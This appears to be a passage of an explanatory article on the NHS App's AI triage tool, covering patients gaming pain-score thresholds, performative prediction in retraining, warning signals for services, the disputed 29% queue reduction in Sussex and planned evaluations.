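In a queue, how much a patient gains by exaggerating also depends on how many others do it. Imagine that 100 patients want 40 appointments, that 20 of them are urgent, and that the practice sees flagged patients first. If everyone is honest, all 20 urgent patients get an appointment and each of the other 80 has a 25% chance. If 20 of those 80 exaggerate, the flagged patients take every appointment, and an honest patient with a minor problem has no chance. If 50 exaggerate, 70 flagged patients compete for 40 appointments, and about 9 of the 20 urgent patients miss out. Each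 additional patient who exaggerates increases what the remaining honest patients could gain by doing the same, at least until flagged patients outnumber the appointments.

### What the calculation leaves out

The basic model assumes that people know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead has people estimate the rule from whatever data they can find. This is closer to a general practice, where patients rely on their last visit and what a neighbour told them. The basic model would not have predicted that some of Rog's patients would accidentally get themselves sent to A&E by exaggerating.

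Even in recent work, such as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), the usual model still assumes that people make the best possible response. Illness makes this unlikely, since someone with a fever of 40 degrees may tap the first answer that looks about right. Habit can also matter more than calculation, as when a patient rings at 8am because she always has.

The inequality also omits distrust. The people in the Würzburg experiment who wrote shorter reports for a chatbot had nothing to gain by it, so the inequality doesn't explain why they did it. Distrust could be treated as an extra burden of typing, but the model can predict behaviour only if such burdens are estimated beforehand, not added later to explain each surprising result.

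Hardt and colleagues tried to allow for gaming when classifying spam reviews on a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how hard it would be for spammers to change their reviews. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was considerably wrong and there was little gaming. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to patients, who may fill in a form a few times a year with a different illness each time, whereas spammers do the same thing repeatedly for money and can learn from each failure.

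### When a tool changes its own data

A practice or supplier that notices the extra sevens may adjust the tool using the answers it has received, but those answers already reflect the old threshold. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

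*θ* stands for the tool's settings, and *D*(*θ*) for the cases that arise when those settings are in use. The aim is to reduce the average error of *θ* on *D*(*θ*). Ordinary training optimizes *θ* on a fixed set of cases, but here changing *θ* also changes the cases.

The pain scores show how this can go wrong. Suppose patients with a true score of 7 or more need a same-day call, everyone exaggerates when it benefits them, and doctors later find out who needed the call. The designer considers missing a patient who needs a call as bad as making an unnecessary one.

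| Threshold in use | Same-day calls | Unnecessary calls | Threshold that looks best on the answers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 600 | 200 | 8 |
| 8 | 500 | 100 | 8 (tied with 6 and 7) |
| 9 | 400 | 0 | 9 (tied with 7 and 8) |

A designer who starts with a threshold of 7 sees from the data that 8 would be better and switches to it. The new data give no reason to go further, because 200 of the 300 patients who now enter 8 need the call. So the designer stays at 8, with 100 unnecessary calls, although a threshold of 9 would produce none. If a missed patient counted more than twice as much as an unnecessary call, the designer would stay at 7.

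Perdomo and colleagues call a setting like 8 "performatively stable", because retraining on the data it produces gives no reason to change it. The "performatively optimal" setting, here 9, is the one that does best once people have responded to it. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable setting if small changes to the tool cause small enough changes in the cases, and if the measure of error is smooth and bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Their proof doesn't cover the count of mistakes used in the table, which is neither smooth nor bowl-shaped.

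The framework also assumes that a given tool produces the same cases whenever it is used. That is doubtful for a new form, because patients may still be learning to use it after six months and their requests will change during flu season.

Data can mislead even when nobody gives a false answer. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients for possible serious infection. Without same-day treatment, 40 of them would become much worse. Treatment prevents this in 30, so the records show that only 10 got worse. A new version trained on those records could estimate the risk from these symptoms at 10% instead of 40%, and rate the next patients as less urgent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the general point that doctors often predict a condition in order to prevent it, and that acting on predictions can make a model perform worse later.

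According to Shaw and colleagues, UK healthcare does not currently use AI devices that learn continuously. Staff can therefore check each new version before it reaches patients, and they could ask whether the previous version influenced its training data.

### Signals a service could measure

The size of a response is hard to predict, so a service would do better to measure it. Its form and phone records may already contain much of the necessary information, but each sign of gaming, bypassing or over-reliance could also have an innocent explanation.

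| Signal | Possible concern | Innocent explanation | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients change an answer after a warning screen | Gaming to avoid A&E | They pressed the wrong button, or the warning made the question clearer | Ring a random sample the same day |
| Patients send several forms within two days | Trying different answers until one works | The problem got worse, or they heard nothing back, like the patients in Devon | Compare the forms side by side |
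| Answers pile up just past a threshold | Exaggerating to qualify | Real cases cluster there, or people prefer certain numbers | See whether the pile-up moves when the threshold does |
| Patients leave the form and telephone | Bypassing the safety questions | The form told them to ring | Record which screen they left |
| Staff accept most of the tool's wrong advice | Automation bias | The cases would have misled anyone | Have colleagues rate the same cases without the advice |

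The pile-up may be the most informative, because where answers are missing shows whether patients raised or lowered their scores. If a practice expected 100 sevens and received 160, while fives and sixes together fell short by 60, about 60 patients probably raised their score. If there were too few nines and too many eights, patients were probably playing down their pain to avoid A&E. But even if the estimate of 60 were exact, it would not show which of the 160 patients had exaggerated, so it could justify changing the question but not refusing anyone a call.

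Acceptance rates, like override rates, mean little without separate figures for right and wrong advice. If a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, staff who accept 95% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice have an overall acceptance rate of 89.5%. Staff who accept 90% of both have almost the same overall rate, but they accept 90 wrong recommendations instead of 40. A service can measure the two rates separately only by finding out what patients needed or by planting errors in practice cases, as researchers have done with doctors.

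These signals would become less useful if the NHS turned them into targets. Hardt and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a practice under pressure to reduce repeat submissions could block patients from sending a second form on the same day. Its figure would improve immediately, but a patient whose chest pain got worse later that day would have to seek help another way.

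### The 29% fall in Sussex

The best-known figure for the NHS App's AI triage tool comes from a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural Sussex practice with 23,000 patients across four sites. According to NHS England, the number of people queuing on the telephone fell by 29% during the trial, and patient satisfaction held steady.

According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool may ask for photos, and it writes a summary for a clinician to review. The practice then phones or texts the patient to say what to do next. If every request in the trial went through this review, the trial can't show whether the tool could safely send patients to a pharmacy by itself.

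A shorter queue benefits the people still in it, but it doesn't show how much the number of calls has fallen. When a telephone line is nearly full, a small drop in calls can shorten the queue a great deal. In the standard model of one receptionist with random arrivals and call lengths, the average number of people waiting is *ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the number of calls arriving divided by the number the receptionist can answer. If she can answer 20 calls an hour and 18 arrive, *ρ* is 0.9 and about 8 people are waiting. If calls then fall by 3.5%, the queue shrinks by 29%.

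Wealden Ridge surely has more than one receptionist, so these are not its real numbers, but they show that the queue could shrink by 29% even if very few patients stopped ringing. An extra receptionist would also shorten the queue, even if the number of calls stayed the same.

Pulse reported that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had moved from the telephone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload had fallen. Stan (July 2026) also noted in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that nobody had independently published the 29% figure. The practice's workload may therefore have risen even though the queue got shorter.

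Some of the fall might have happened anyway. In south-east England, which includes Sussex, online requests to GP practices rose from 540,000 in December 2024 to 1.2 million in December 2025, according to NHS England (2026). With so many patients moving online, telephone queues may have shortened even at practices that had no AI tool.

The choice of practices also affects a pilot's results. In March 2026 an NHS England director said that the pilots involved "a couple of GP practices" that were already buying AI triage to manage demand, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Practices tend to look for such a tool when their queues are unusually bad, and such queues often improve without any help.

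Other practices have reported similar or larger improvements from changes that need not involve AI. In NHS England's *West Midlands GP practices improve access by embracing technology and increasing appointments* (2025), a GP says that average telephone waits at one partnership fell from 48 minutes to 6 after it introduced a new telephone system and total triage, in which staff assess every request before offering an appointment. At a practice in Thurrock, Essex, total triage with clinicians reviewing every request cut calls by 25%, according to Think Digital Partners' *AI, cloud and CMS* (2025). These success stories have the same weaknesses as the Sussex figure, but they suggest that the app's tool should have to outperform a well-run ordinary form, not just an overloaded telephone line.

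### What a better comparison would need

To measure the effect on total demand, researchers would have to count requests by every route, including unanswered calls, and group contacts about the same problem. They would then compare the change at practices with the tool to the change at similar practices without it. If weekly requests per 1,000 patients rose from 80 to 92 at practices with the tool and from 80 to 88 at those without it, the tool would account for about 4 of the 12 extra requests.

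Foundry Healthcare in East Sussex has 28,500 patients, and its GPs have triaged online requests throughout the day since April 2024, according to NHS England's *Patients gain greater choice and flexibility to contact their GP* (2025). If it were compared with Wealden Ridge, a doctor's retirement or a local outbreak could account for the whole difference, because there would be only one practice on each side.

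The next stage offers a better opportunity to measure these responses. According to HTN, the first 200,000 patients due to get the tool are in London. That is about as many patients as nine practices the size of Wealden Ridge would have. If NHS England chose at random the order in which practices received the tool, the later ones could serve as a comparison for the earlier ones. Researchers should also count contacts with pharmacies, NHS 111 and A&E, in case the work has only moved there.

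Patient satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, because a patient whom the tool has wrongly reassured may be satisfied at first. To assess safety, clinicians could review a random sample of requests, including those the tool rated as routine, without seeing its ratings. Researchers could also compare how long urgent patients waited and how many had an emergency admission soon afterwards.

Serious harm is rare, so researchers would need many requests to measure whether a triage tool changes how often it happens. If a dangerous delay followed 1 request in 1,000 without the tool and 2 in 1,000 with it, they would need about 23,500 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if patients at the same practice had similar outcomes. A national service can handle that many requests fairly quickly, but one trial practice might not, particularly if few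 of its patients used the tool.

Some of this research has begun. A registered University of Manchester study, *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*, is now enrolling. It compares AI triage with no AI triage to establish how accurate the technology is and whether it treats all patients fairly.

### The Oxford and RAND evaluation

Shaw and colleagues, who describe behaviour as unpredictable in their evaluation protocol, will study how practices use AI triage tools, what good use would look like and how the NHS should monitor it. They will not measure the effect of AI triage on demand or safety. They plan 25 to 30 interviews with patients, staff, officials and suppliers. They will also watch six to eight members of practice staff use the tools while explaining what they are doing, including at two of NHS England's pilot sites if those sites agree. They will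 then hold five workshops to try to reconcile what patients, clinicians, suppliers and policymakers want.

Direct observation can help explain why people respond as they do. A researcher watching a receptionist copy requests into a separate list would discover a workaround that no log records. Observation can't show how often this happens, and staff may follow the official procedure more closely when a researcher is sitting beside them.

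A more avoidable weakness of the literature review is that its criteria exclude digital triage that doesn't use AI, which could rule out much of the research on eConsult and NHS 111. Most of what researchers know about patients gaming or bypassing triage comes from non-AI tools, and a patient who wants to avoid A&E is unlikely to care whether a fixed rule or a learned model sends her there.

The part most relevant to prediction is a framework for monitoring AI triage once it is in use. The team plans to develop it by reviewing 20 to 25 sources, interviewing another 10 to 12 people and holding a workshop. The framework will propose what to measure and consider what results should lead a service to review, suspend or withdraw the tool. This is sensible because a service can decide in advance how many patients changing their answers would be too many, even if it can't forecast how many will.

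The team planned to send a draft of the framework to the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England by the end of November 2026, and the final version by the end of December. The project is due to finish in January 2027, and the team is due to submit a paper to a journal in February. In June 2026 the project page of the DECIDE Centre, the Oxford and RAND partnership behind the evaluation, listed aims and methods but no results. Officials receive regular updates, so they may know of findings before the public.

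The expansion in London doesn't have to wait for any of this. Practices that start using the tool before the framework arrives should first record their calls, online requests and waiting times, because it will be hard to work out later how many patients used to hang up.
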